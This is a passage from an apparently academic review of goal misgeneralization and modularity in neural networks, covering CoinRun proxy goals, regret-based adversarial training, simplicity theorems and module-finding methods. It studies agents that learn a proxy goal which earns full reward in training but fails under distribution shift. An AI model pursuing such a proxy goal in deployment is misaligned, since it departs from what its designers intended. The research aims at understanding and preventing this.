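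### Three predictions

If the premises hold, a change in one mechanism of the environment should damage one part of a frozen network and leave the others working. Testing this requires intervening on the network, since behavior alone can be ambiguous. If an agent has a "right end" selector, overwriting the selector's output with the coin's true position should raise its score from 32% to 95% without changing the navigator. An agent with the undivided rule has no component whose output could be overwritten to produce this improvement. A shift in a different mechanism, such as a new kind of enemy, should make the selector-and-navigator agent worse at clearing obstacles without changing its choice of target.

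If a network is modular, further training should mostly change the part that went wrong. If CoinRun training continues with the coin in random places, the selector should change a lot and the navigator very little. The agent should learn the new behavior from few examples without getting worse at jumping.

Separate parts may not be enough for this. In training, an algorithm sends each part a feedback signal that determines how it changes, and Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment*, argue that these signals must be independent too. Their condition is

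I(δ₁, ..., δ_T | x, f) = 0,

where δ₁ to δ_T are the feedback signals for the decisions at steps 1 to T, x is the record of what the agent did, and f stands for its current decision-making functions. The condition means that, given x and f, knowing one signal does not help describe the others.

Chang and colleagues prove that every policy-gradient method violates the condition. These methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, and because the probabilities must add up to 1, the feedback for one action depends on the scores of all the others. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with PPO, a policy-gradient method. In CoinRun, an agent that jumps perfectly but misses the coin gets a low total reward for the episode, so training may alter its jumping as well as its choice of target.

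To test the theory, Chang and colleagues trained agents on small tasks with two or three decisions in a row, then changed each task so that only one decision had to change. They compared three algorithms. In the first, each action had its own network, which bid for the right to act, and feedback came from one step at a time. The second was ordinary PPO, and the third was PPO with a separate network for each action. All three learned the original tasks at broadly similar speeds, but the bidding algorithm adapted fastest in all nine changed tasks. When the last of three decisions had to change, it was 13.9 times as efficient as ordinary PPO. The PPO agent with separate networks first unlearned the two earlier decisions, which had been correct, and then had to relearn them.

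In another of their experiments, separate networks were enough for efficient relearning. Agents learned one task, then a second that needed different actions, and then returned to the first. The bidding algorithm relearned the first task more than ten times as efficiently as ordinary PPO, but PPO with separate networks did about equally well. The tasks were tiny, so the effects may differ in size in larger agents. The results are still a reason to consider the training algorithm as well as the network before predicting how local a change will be.

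The third prediction is that someone who has the network and its training data, but has not seen it in the test levels, should be able to forecast which behaviors will survive. All the policies in the table score 90% in training, so a forecast based on training scores would be the same for all of them. A successful forecast based on structure would be 95% for the agent with the "coin" selector and 32% for the agent with the "right end" selector. This requires knowing what the selector responds to, unlike the retraining prediction, because a change can be confined to the selector even if nobody knows which goal it held.

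### When two goals earn the same reward

The main objection to the inference is that modularity may show that a network has a part that represents a goal without showing which goal that is. In the training levels of CoinRun, a "coin" selector and a "right end" selector output the same target, earn the same reward, and work equally well with the same navigator. Finding that the network divides into a selector and a navigator would therefore not tell us which selector it contains.

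*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* formalizes the problem. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals, U and Ũ, if both have the same set of optimal policies under every training distribution. The two goals diverge substantially if, under some other distribution, every policy optimal for Ũ does very badly as measured by U.

Suppose that a training method could produce any agent that performs optimally in training. If the training environment does not distinguish the intended goal, U, from a substantially different goal, Ũ, the method could produce an agent that pursues Ũ elsewhere. An agent that pursues Ũ everywhere is also optimal for U throughout training, so nothing in training rules it out. This shows that misgeneralization is possible, but not that it is likely, and it assumes that the method is no more likely to produce one optimal agent than another.

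There are usually more than two candidate goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) considers a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese. Its goal might be that particular piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and it might want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. Adding a condition to a goal's description always gives another candidate, and many of these candidates lead to the same behavior in training.

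### How many exceptions settle the goal

Strictly speaking, including some levels where the goals conflict removes the ambiguity. But in experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, standard training still produced agents with the wrong goal until such levels made up 1% to 10% of the total, depending on the task.

Their definition of these levels is asymmetric. A level fails to distinguish the proxy from the true goal if every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. The converse need not hold, because the concern is whether training ever penalizes an agent for pursuing the proxy. A level is distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy falls short of the best true score by more than C.

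A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can look nearly optimal in training but do worse in deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a share β of deployment levels are distinguishing, such a policy can fall short of the best average score by more than βC. If scores range from 0 to 1, β is 90%, and C is 0.5, that shortfall is more than 0.45.

Their remedy, training against an adversary, aims to minimize worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. A perfect policy would have no regret on any level. If training gets within ε of that ideal, the agent's average regret is at most ε on any mixture of levels the adversary could choose. The deployment levels are one such mixture, so the same bound applies to them.

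In practice, the adversary has to find the distinguishing levels and identify them as important. The simpler of the two methods tested stores levels on which the agent has had high regret and replays them. The more advanced one also makes small edits to those levels. In the task with cheese in the corner, every version tested learned the right goal when only 1% of levels were distinguishing. With no distinguishing levels, the replay method had none to find, but the editing method could still succeed if its edits could move the cheese out of the corner.

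The editing method did worse than standard training on keys and chests when it had to estimate regret. It treated the highest score the agent had achieved on a level as the best possible score. Agents rarely scored high by chance in levels with many keys and few chests, so the estimates were biased, and the adversary did not favor the levels that would have corrected the agent. The approach also depends on a reliable reward for the true goal in the distinguishing levels, and designers may not have one in situations they failed to anticipate.

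Some of the agents had learned neither goal exactly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed and moved the cheese to each possible position. With better training methods or more levels that distinguished the two goals, agents succeeded at a larger share of the positions. An intermediate agent goes to the cheese in some positions but not others, which neither a "cheese" selector nor a "corner" selector would explain.

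These agents all had the same architecture. The range of levels they trained on determined which goal they pursued, so no one could have predicted the outcome from how the designers had divided the network.

### Does simplicity settle the goal?

A possible reply is that training is more likely to produce some successful agents than others. If learning algorithms favor simple solutions, we may be able to predict which of several equally rewarded goals an agent will learn. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) prove a theorem about one kind of simplicity, in which a rule depends on few features of its input.

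One example is a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs in which the top-left pixel is always red. The rule "answer correctly if the pixel is red, and give the opposite answer if it is yellow" fits the training data perfectly but fails on every photograph in which that pixel is yellow. We can reject this rule as needlessly complicated, since it depends on the pixel as well as the animal.

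For the theorem, suppose that each input has n features and that the true rule f depends on at most k of them. The learner considers only rules that also depend on at most k features. It needs a number of training examples on the order of

(d + k log n) / ε,

ignoring some logarithmic factors. Here d measures how flexible the rules are once we have chosen their k features, and ε is the error we are willing to accept. With high probability, every such rule h that fits all the training examples will have an error of at most ε on the test data, as long as one condition holds. The features used by f or h must have the same joint distribution in training and in the test. All the other features can change in any way.

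The proof relies on neither rule responding to the other features. How often h and f disagree therefore depends only on the features they use, and it stays the same if the distribution of those features does. Searching for the right features adds little difficulty, because the number of features enters only through its logarithm. Going from a thousand features to a million only doubles the term k log n.

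To apply this to CoinRun, we can imagine a selector that decides, one place at a time, whether it is the target. Let c be 1 if the coin is there and w be 1 if the place is at the right-hand wall, with each otherwise 0. The true rule is "c = 1", but c and w are always equal in training, so the rule "w = 1" fits just as well, and each rule uses only one feature.

The theorem's condition holds for the rule "c = 1", because each level still contains one coin and the distribution of c stays the same. The condition fails for "w = 1", because there it applies to the joint distribution of c and w, which changes when the coin moves away from the wall. The theorem therefore guarantees that the "coin" selector will carry over, but not that the "right end" selector will. It doesn't determine which of them training will produce. Simplicity can exclude strange goals, such as "go to the coin unless the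 background is new", but not an equally simple proxy.

A more general version of the theorem needs only partial overlap. If anything that happens reasonably often in the test was at least r times as probable in training, the required number of examples grows by a factor of about 1/r. In CoinRun, if a share α of the training levels have randomly placed coins, as all the test levels do, then r is at least α. A share of 2% multiplies the required number of examples by about 50, and a share of 0.001% multiplies it by about 100,000. If no training levels have randomly placed coins, r is zero and the guarantee no longer holds.

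This guarantee covers rules that fit every training example, including the rare exceptions, but reinforcement learning often stops at a policy that is only nearly optimal.

Aaronson and colleagues also examined sparsity in census data. They trained models on Californians to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested them on Texans. The data had 711 columns, and a penalty controlled how many the model used. With about 100 columns, accuracy was 87.5% on new Californians and 86.8% on Texans. With about 700, accuracy in California was almost the same, but in Texas it fell to 77.3%. The models with more columns used ones whose distributions differed more between the two states. The result fits the theory, but as Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge, it shows an association and does not verify the overlap condition.

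### When the wrong goal is simpler

Langosco and colleagues expected proxies to be easier to learn than the intended goal, either because they depend on simpler features or because they give the agent more frequent signs of progress. For example, an agent can move right without recognizing a coin.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, derive how long a simpler but worse policy can keep its advantage. They study an idealized learner that updates its beliefs about policies as it sees more episodes. After n episodes, it favors the policies with the lowest value of

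n · G + λ · log n.

G is the policy's regret and λ is a measure of its complexity. Roughly, λ is low when many nearby settings of the weights perform almost as well. The first term grows faster than the second, so regret eventually decides the matter. Before that, the learner can prefer a simple policy with higher regret. The switch occurs when

n / log n = (difference in λ) / (difference in G).

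The team tested the idea on a simulated mouse in an open 11-by-11 grid. In one set of 25 runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of levels and placed at random in the rest. The agent typically learned in three stages. At first, it moved up or left with equal probability wherever it was. Next, it headed for the corner but passed through the cheese if it lay on a shortest path there. Finally, it went directly to the cheese. The average estimates of λ for the three stages were 28, 126 and 329, and regret fell sharply at each transition. If training had stopped at the second stage, the agent would have had a proxy goal.

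The formula also suggests why rare exceptions correct an agent so slowly. Suppose heading for the corner adds 0.1 to regret on each level with randomly placed cheese and nothing on the others. If half the levels have random cheese, the difference in average regret is 0.05. With the measured complexities of 126 and 329, the switch comes after about 43,000 episodes. If only 5% of levels have random cheese, it comes after about 540,000. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has worked out exactly how the idealized learner relates to ordinary training.

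Simplicity can therefore help predict which goal a network will learn, though the prediction may be that it will misgeneralize. Making that prediction would require knowing the complexity of each candidate goal before training, but Elliott and colleagues estimated complexity from networks that had already learned the policies. Their measure also differs from counting features, and the two could rank the same pair of goals differently.

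### When both goals are equally simple

If neither goal is simpler, chance can determine which one an agent learns. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, reexamined the finding that agents trained to reach a yellow line later prefer a yellow gem to a red line. They trained more than 1,000 agents in small mazes. Within each experiment, the agents differed only in the random seed, which set their initial weights and training levels.

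The agents received each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either grid. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered a choice between a yellow gem and a green line, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem. Most navigated as well as before. In mazes with black backgrounds, about as many agents favored a red line as a green one, though many had no strong preference.

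The apparent preference for color over shape was thus partly an arbitrary choice of which grid to use. An agent's preference between red and green lines accounted for only 56% of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line, so the choice of grid was not the whole explanation. There were also rare exceptions. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

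These results count against the fourth premise. The agents in each experiment had the same architecture, reward and distribution of training levels, so a forecast based only on those facts would be the same for all of them and wrong for many. Whether a particular agent relies on the red or the green grid depends on its weights, so inspecting the trained network could reveal which one it uses, provided that an identifiable part of the network encodes the goal.

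## Whether trained networks divide into modules

Looking for the part of a network that holds a goal makes sense only if trained networks divide into modules. Researchers have to look for these modules after training, and what they find depends on their method. Some group neurons by their connections. Others search for the smallest set of weights that can perform a given function, or compare the neurons that matter most for different tasks.

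### Clustering the connections

On one definition, a module is a group of neurons with strong connections inside the group and weak connections to the rest. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, took the size of each weight, ignoring its sign, as the strength of a connection. An algorithm then divided each network into 12 groups, X₁ to X₁₂, looking for a division with a low value of

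n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ).

W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the connections leaving a group. The group's volume, vol(Xᵢ), is the sum of the connection strengths of every neuron in the group. If a network has just two groups, each with a volume of 100, and the connections between them have a total strength of 10, the n-cut is 10/100 + 10/100 = 0.2. A lower n-cut means a cleaner division.

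Unevenly sized weights can produce clusters on their own, so Filan and colleagues also compared each network with copies whose weights were shuffled within each layer. All six large image classifiers they tested were reliably more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. A mid-sized classifier usually did no better than its shuffled copies unless its training included both dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and pruning, which removes weights.

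Clusterability also depended on the task. Filan and colleagues trained networks on pictures of two handwritten digits side by side. In one version, the digits were the same and the network had to name the digit. In the other, the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so it could benefit from processing each half separately before combining the results. The networks that added the digits were more clusterable than their shuffled copies.

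This measure uses only the weights, so it doesn't show whether a cluster has a distinct function or what that function is. Some networks had an n-cut near zero only because small groups of neurons had become disconnected from the rest, and Filan and colleagues retrained them. Clustering can also miss a real division, because two functions can use the same neurons but different weights, as Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber point out in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020).

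*Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups neurons that are highly active on the same samples of text. The method puts every neuron in exactly one module, and the researchers choose the number of modules in advance, so it will return separate modules even if the model's functions overlap heavily.

### Finding the weights for a function

Csordás and colleagues search for the weights that perform a given function. They train a network on a whole task, freeze its weights, and pick one function, such as addition in a network that can both add and multiply. They then learn a mask that keeps some weights and sets the others to zero.

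Each weight has an adjustable number lᵢ, and the mask keeps the weight with probability σ(lᵢ) = 1/(1 + e^(−lᵢ)). This probability starts at 0.9. Training tries out random masks and adjusts the numbers to reduce

error on the chosen function + α Σ lᵢ.

The second term pushes every weight toward removal, so a weight tends to stay only if the function depends on it. At the end, the mask keeps the weights whose probability exceeds one half. It can't rescale them, because rescaling might create a function the network never learned. The researchers set α by raising it until a mask for the whole task starts to reduce accuracy, then lowering it slightly.

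They used masks to test for two properties. A network shows specialization if it uses different parts for different functions, and reuse if it uses the same part wherever the same function is needed. To test for specialization, they trained networks to add or multiply two numbers below 100, keeping only the last two digits of the answer. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs. To test for reuse, they trained networks to compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum.

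The table shows the effect of removing all the weights in one function's mask. Before removal, every network performed almost perfectly. The feedforward network passes its input through a series of layers once, while the recurrent network processes it over several steps.

| Functions learned | Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on that function | Accuracy on the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and multiplication | Feedforward | Addition | 13% | 69% |
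| Addition and multiplication | Feedforward | Multiplication | 17% | 20% |
| Addition and multiplication | Recurrent | Addition | 2% | 6% |
| Addition and multiplication | Recurrent | Multiplication | 2% | 1% |
| Two additions | Feedforward | First addition | 20% | 94% |
| Two additions | Recurrent | First addition | 2% | 100% |

The weights for addition and multiplication did specialize to some extent. The masks for the two operations shared fewer weights in the middle layers than at the input and output, and a feedforward network with only its addition weights would add even when instructed to multiply. But removing the weights for one operation usually ruined the other as well, so the two were not modules that could be removed separately.

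The two additions were much easier to separate, although they are the same operation. The networks had learned addition separately for each pair of inputs. To check that their method could detect reuse, Csordás and colleagues edited a network so that its middle layers received identical signals from both pairs. The masks then showed almost complete sharing between the two additions.

Sharing thus depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on how similar the functions were. Another experiment used handwritten digits with the pixels scrambled differently for each task. The tasks shared less than 20% of their weights until the network began to run out of free ones, even though a new first layer could have undone the scrambling and let the network reuse everything after it. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard to learn because the same weights have to both move data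 to the right place and transform it.

If a network does not reuse the same module for a skill across contexts, evidence about that skill in one context may not apply in another. For example, a network with a separate adder for each of two contexts could stop adding correctly in one after a distribution shift but still add correctly in the other.

### Rules or particular combinations

A network that reuses its parts should be able to apply a familiar rule to a new combination. SCAN, a set of simple language tasks, tests this by having networks translate commands into moves, so "jump twice" becomes two jumps. Earlier researchers found that networks did badly on combinations containing "jump" if they had seen "jump" only on its own in training, even though they had seen other actions in combinations.

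Csordás and colleagues tested whether such networks lack the general rules or merely fail to connect "jump" with them. They trained networks on the full range of commands, including combinations with "jump", then learned masks using only the restricted set. Other actions in that set require the rule for "twice", so a mask should keep any weights that implement it for all actions. Yet the masked networks did much worse on combinations with "jump". In a recurrent network, the mask had removed almost half of the final-layer weights for the jump output.

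The networks had therefore learned some weights for particular command combinations, even though the same rules covered all of them. They had probably learned something more general too, because the masked networks still did better than networks trained only on the restricted set. Similarly, in a test with school mathematics, masks learned on easy problems removed weights that the network needed for hard problems of the same type.

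Image classifiers also had specialized weights. When Csordás and colleagues removed the weights that a small classifier needed for only one of its ten classes, its performance fell by 40% to 60% on that class and changed little on the others. Without its airplane weights, it often labeled airplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds.

A mask shows that one set of weights is enough to perform a function, but other sets may work too. In the two-addition experiment, Csordás and colleagues also removed one addition's weights from only the middle layers and restored every weight in the input and output layers. The networks still scored about 90% on both additions, which suggests that they contained several largely independent subnetworks that could each add well. Deleting the weights a mask finds therefore doesn't guarantee that the network loses the ability.

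### Circuits for ten string operations

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) compared circuits for ten related operations on strings of symbols, such as copying a string, reversing it, repeating it, and swapping its first and last symbols. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on these operations. It had about 58 million weights. For each operation, they then learned a mask over the neurons' activity instead of the weights. They replaced any activity the mask removed with that neuron's average value.

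The circuits ranged in size from 13% of the model's activations for copying to 39% for placing the second of two strings before the first. Mondorf and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of activations in both by the number in either. Most pairs overlapped by 20% to 30%. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting (moving the first symbol to the end) overlapped with one another by 36% to 42%. Each of these three circuits used 16% of the activations, and two random selections of that size would overlap by only about 9%.

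Overlap between two circuits shows that they share components, but it doesn't show that either can perform the other's operation. The reversing and swapping circuits overlapped by 42%, yet the reversing circuit swapped correctly only 1% of the time. When run on copying, the circuit for repeating a string was 90% accurate, but the copying circuit never repeated a string correctly, although repeating is just copying twice.

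Combining circuits sometimes produced a new ability. Neither the repeating circuit nor the reversing circuit could reliably echo a string, which means writing it out with an extra copy of its last symbol. Together they echoed strings with 78% accuracy. But the combination repeated strings with only 69% accuracy, down from 86%, and reversed them with 10%, down from 96%. If these circuits were cleanly separate modules, combining them should not have lowered accuracy so much.

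The method correctly found every neuron in test networks whose circuits the researchers already knew. In the trained model, however, replacing activity with zero instead of its average produced noticeably different circuits, so the boundaries depended partly on how the researchers removed activity.

### Four domains in large language models

The most extensive evidence comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested six models with 24 billion to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks. They grouped the tasks into four domains that neuroscientists have linked to different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning.

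Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". The researchers used attribution patching, which estimates how much each neuron contributes to the difference between the answers. The score for neuron i is

(zᵢ original − zᵢ alternative) × ∂m/∂zᵢ.

Here zᵢ is the neuron's activity on each question, and m is how strongly the model prefers the original answer to the alternative. The derivative is the rate at which this preference changes with the neuron's activity. A neuron whose activity differs by 2 between the questions scores 0.6 if the derivative is 0.3, and zero if the neuron has no influence on the answer.

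For each task, Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured overlap as Mondorf and colleagues did. Overlap averaged 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. An algorithm that grouped the tasks by overlap alone largely reproduced the four domains.

An overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks share roughly 23% of their top neurons, so even tasks in the same domain mostly use different ones. For tasks in different domains, the share is about 6%, which is still well above the 0.1% that random sets of this size would share.

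Attribution scores are estimates based on small changes, so Han and colleagues checked them by ablation. While the model worked on one task, they replaced the activity of the top neurons for a different task with the values those neurons would have had on the other question in the pair. For example, the top neurons for addition might receive misleading values while the model predicted a program's output. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain, but by only 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

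| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy drop within the domain | Accuracy drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

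Language was the most separate domain. For social reasoning, the difference between the two accuracy drops was not statistically significant. All six models showed the overall pattern.

To test whether tasks in the same domain share neurons simply because they use similar words, Han and colleagues sorted the tasks by the similarity of their questions. Even the best of four similarity measures matched the domains much less well than neuron overlap did. They also ran the overlap analysis on GPT-2, a much older model with 124 million weights. GPT-2 got both questions in a pair right 77% of the time in language but no more than 9% of the time in any other domain, where it tended to give the same answer to both. Its neuron overlap separated language from everything else, but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. This suggests that the finer divisions come with the ability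 to solve the tasks, though GPT-2 is also far smaller than the other models.

The divisions are clearest among the few most important neurons. Among the top 0.05%, overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap across them. Among the top 5%, it was only 1.4 times as high (14.1% against 10.2%). Some of this decline follows mathematically from comparing larger sets, but the effects of ablation also became less domain-specific. In a 32-billion-parameter model, overwriting the top 5% of neurons for a domain lowered accuracy by 43.0 points in that domain and by 16.6 points in the others.

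The damage also depended on how the researchers overwrote the neurons. In the same model, giving the top 0.1% of formal-reasoning neurons misleading values lowered accuracy on other formal tasks by 32.9 points, while setting them to zero lowered it by only 6.2. The model apparently performed fairly well without these neurons, so they are better evidence of specialization than of a module that contains the whole ability. The analysis also left out attention, which moves information between words, so it could not show whether the domains share this part of the model.

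### Why modules might form

Biologists have asked why evolution produces modules when a non-modular design often performs just as well. One influential answer comes from Kashtan and Alon (2005), who simulated the evolution of logic circuits and small neural networks. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (Lorenz, Jeng and Deem, 2011) describes their results. With a fixed goal, no modules emerged, and populations that started out modular soon became less so. When the goal changed regularly and each new goal shared subgoals with the previous one, modules emerged and evolution was faster. Random changes of goal did not produce modules.

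These are called modularly varying goals. In the logic-circuit experiment, the goal changed every 20 generations, according to *Evolution of Modularity*.

Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, studied the effect in a model simple enough to solve with algebra. An individual is a table of numbers A, which turns inputs V into outputs. Its fitness is

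F₀ − ε‖A‖² − ‖AV − U‖²,

where F₀ is a constant and U is the desired output. The last term penalizes errors, and the term with ε makes large numbers in A costly.

A small example shows how changing goals can favor modules. Suppose an individual multiplies two inputs by the weights a₁ and a₂ and adds the results to get one output. Goal 1 is to output 1 when the inputs are (1, 1), and goal 2 is to output 1 when they are (1, −1). The weights (1, 0) meet both goals and ignore the second input. The weights (½, ½) meet only goal 1, but their squares add up to ½ instead of 1, which is an advantage if large weights are penalized. A fixed goal therefore favors mixing the inputs, but an individual with weights (½, ½) fails when goal 2 arrives, so switching between the goals favors keeping the inputs separate. If the switching stops, the mixed design regains its advantage, which fits the loss of modularity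 in the simulations.

Later simulations have not always produced modules. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) found that simulated gene networks evolving to match alternating targets did not become more modular under any settings tried, even when only half of the target genes affected fitness. An informal attempt to repeat Kashtan and Alon's neural-network experiment also produced non-modular networks, although it used a simpler rule for choosing parents. One possible reason is that repeated switching between the same two goals can favor a non-modular network that is good at that switch.

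Penalizing connections may produce modules more reliably than changing goals does. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (2024) describes an experiment in which Clune and colleagues evolved networks to recognize objects on the left and right of an eight-pixel image. Selecting for performance alone produced non-modular networks that adapted slowly to new environments, so the team also selected for fewer connections. The model by Kashtan and colleagues also penalizes large weights, so it doesn't isolate the effect of changing goals.

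Han and colleagues propose a different explanation for language models, whose training did not penalize them for using many neurons at once. Predicting the next word of a detective story can require grammar, logic, physics and an understanding of motives at the same time. Separate neurons would stop these computations from interfering with one another and let the model improve at one without damaging another. This is plausible, but Han and colleagues examined finished models and did not test whether interference had caused the divisions.

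### Skills, and other people's goals

Nearly all of the functions in these experiments are skills, such as adding numbers, editing strings or recognizing airplanes. One social-reasoning task in the study by Han and colleagues involves goals. The model is told that Ali goes to the gym every day and is asked what Ali wants. But working out that Ali wants to exercise is also a skill, and the neurons involved need not affect the model's own goals.

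Goal-directed agents have also shown modules, but again for skills. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) describes agents trained by reinforcement learning to navigate simple environments. As the researchers strengthened a training pressure toward sparse connections, the networks divided into one module for horizontal movement and another for vertical. Neither module selected a target for the rest of the network to reach.

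The theory of modularly varying goals gives a reason to doubt that CoinRun agents would form a separate selector. An agent that must pursue many targets with the same navigation skills benefits from a part that can change the target without changing the navigation. The CoinRun agents had only one target, so this pressure was missing.

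## Whether modular networks generalize and adapt better

Researchers can test whether modules help a network cope with distribution shift by comparing networks that differ only in how modular they are. This is a better test than finding modules in a trained network, which does not show that the modules help. To make a network more modular, researchers can build the modules in before training or train it in a way that encourages modules to form.

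When a modular network does better, it may be because its modules match the structure of the task, or because dividing a network helps regardless of what the modules do. If only matching modules help, knowing that a network is modular isn't enough to predict which behaviors will survive distribution shift.

### Data generated by known rules

With real data, nobody knows the true structure of the task, so it is hard to tell whether a network's modules match it. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, avoided this problem by generating data from rules they had chosen. Each example contains an input x and a label c that identifies the rule. If x is (1, 2), for instance, the answer is 3 when c stands for addition and 2 when it stands for multiplication. In the simplest of their data sets, each rule is a different weighted sum of two inputs:

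y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂.

Their other data sets consist of sequences, in which the rule can change from one position to the next.

They compared four kinds of model, all of which receive both x and c. The undivided model is a single network. The other three have as many modules as there are rules, and their output is

ŷ = Σ pₘ ŷₘ,

where ŷₘ is the answer from module m and pₘ is its activation, or share of the final answer. These three differ only in how they set the activations.

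| Model | How it sets the activations | Experiments in which it did best |
|---|---|---|
| Undivided | No modules | 10.8% |
| Modular | Learns to set them from x and c | 7.3% |
| Modular, guided by the rule | Learns to set them from c alone | 20.5% |
| Perfectly specialized | Researchers assign one module to each rule | 61.4% |

Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models on tasks with 2 to 32 rules. They tested the models on the training distribution and under two simple shifts that left the rules unchanged, one to more widely spread inputs and one to sequences of a different length. Perfect specialization helped both in-distribution and out-of-distribution, especially when there were many rules. With few rules, the undivided network often did about as well as the others and sometimes better.

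The ordinary modular model beat the undivided one in 59.6% of experiments, usually by a small margin. Dividing the network therefore helped a little by itself, and matching the modules to the rules helped much more. Given enough capacity, the undivided network can represent every function that the modular ones can, so the perfectly specialized model won because training found better solutions for it, not because it could represent more functions.

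The ordinary modular models fell short in two ways, which the researchers measured separately. Collapse means that some modules go largely unused. If there are R equally common rules and p(m) is the average activation of module m, the average collapse is

R/(R − 1) · Σ max(0, 1/R − p(m)).

Poor specialization means that a module's activation says little about which rule is in force. One of the three measures of this is

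1 − I(m; r) / log R,

where I(m; r) is the mutual information between modules and rules, or how much knowing one reveals about the other. Both scores are 0 for a perfectly specialized model.

Suppose a model has four modules for four rules, but one module is never active and another handles two rules. Its collapse score is 4/3 × 1/4, or about 0.33, and its specialization score is 0.25. If all four modules instead contributed equally to every rule, there would be no collapse, but the specialization score would be 1, the worst possible.

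Both problems grew worse as the number of rules increased and eased slightly when only the rule label determined the activations. Ordinary training thus failed to find the right division even with the right number of modules and a rule label on every example.

Mittal and colleagues used unlimited training data, so their experiments could not show whether modular models need less data. Scherrer and colleagues had found that needing less data was the main benefit of giving a model the true causal structure. Mittal and colleagues also did not tune the training settings for each model, and tuning might have changed the size of the gaps between models.

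### Recurrent independent mechanisms

Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, designed a network around the idea that a shift changes few causal mechanisms. They give the example of two balls that move independently except when they collide. In an ordinary recurrent network, which keeps a running state as it works through a sequence, every part of the state can affect every other part. Their design, known as RIMs, divides the state among several modules with separate weights. At each time step:

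1. Each module uses its own state to form a query, which it compares with every element of the current input and with an extra element made only of zeros.
2. The modules that pay the least attention to the empty element become active. The designers set the number of active modules in advance.
3. Each active module updates its state using its own weights. Inactive modules keep their states unchanged.
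4. The active modules read from the states of all the modules, including the inactive ones, and add the result to their own states.

The reading in steps 1 and 4 uses the formula

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V.

Q contains the queries, K contains a key describing each element, V contains the elements' contents, and d is the length of a key. For each query, softmax turns its matches with the keys into positive weights that add up to 1. If six modules put weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9 on the empty element and four can be active, the four with the lowest weights are active.

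Goyal and colleagues compared RIMs with an LSTM, a standard recurrent network with an undivided state. In one task, the network received ten digits, then a long run of blanks, and then had to reproduce the digits. Training used 50 blanks and the test used 200. In another, it classified images of handwritten digits that it received one pixel at a time, and the test images had a higher resolution than the training images. In a third, it imitated an expert controlling a simulated running animal, and the test added noise to the animal's joints. The table shows results after each shift.

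| Test | LSTM | Six modules, some active | Six modules, all active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying after 200 blanks (error) | 3.56 | 0.00 | 0.7 |
| Digits at 19 × 19 pixels (accuracy) | 52.2% | 73.4% | 56.2% |
| Running with joint noise (reward) | 2,500 | 3,800 | 2,700 |

RIMs did only slightly better than the LSTM on the digits and the running task when every module was active at every step. Most of the benefit on those tasks came from leaving some modules inactive. On the copying task, even a version with a single module had an error of 0.2, far below the LSTM's. Because that version isn't divided into modules, its advantage must come from another part of the design, such as the attention mechanism.

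The number of active modules also affected accuracy in ways that are hard to explain. On the digits, accuracy was 73.4% with four active modules but 43.1% with five, which is worse than the LSTM. These figures are averages of just three runs.

RIMs also predicted the motion of bouncing balls better than the LSTM when the number of balls changed between training and test. To see whether the modules matched the balls, Goyal and colleagues gave each of six modules its own horizontal strip of the picture and allowed four to be active. Early in training, the active modules closely followed the positions of the four balls, but this match weakened as training continued. They suggest that the network no longer needed constant visual input about the balls once it could predict their motion. If they are right, good predictions did not require a lasting match between active modules and objects.

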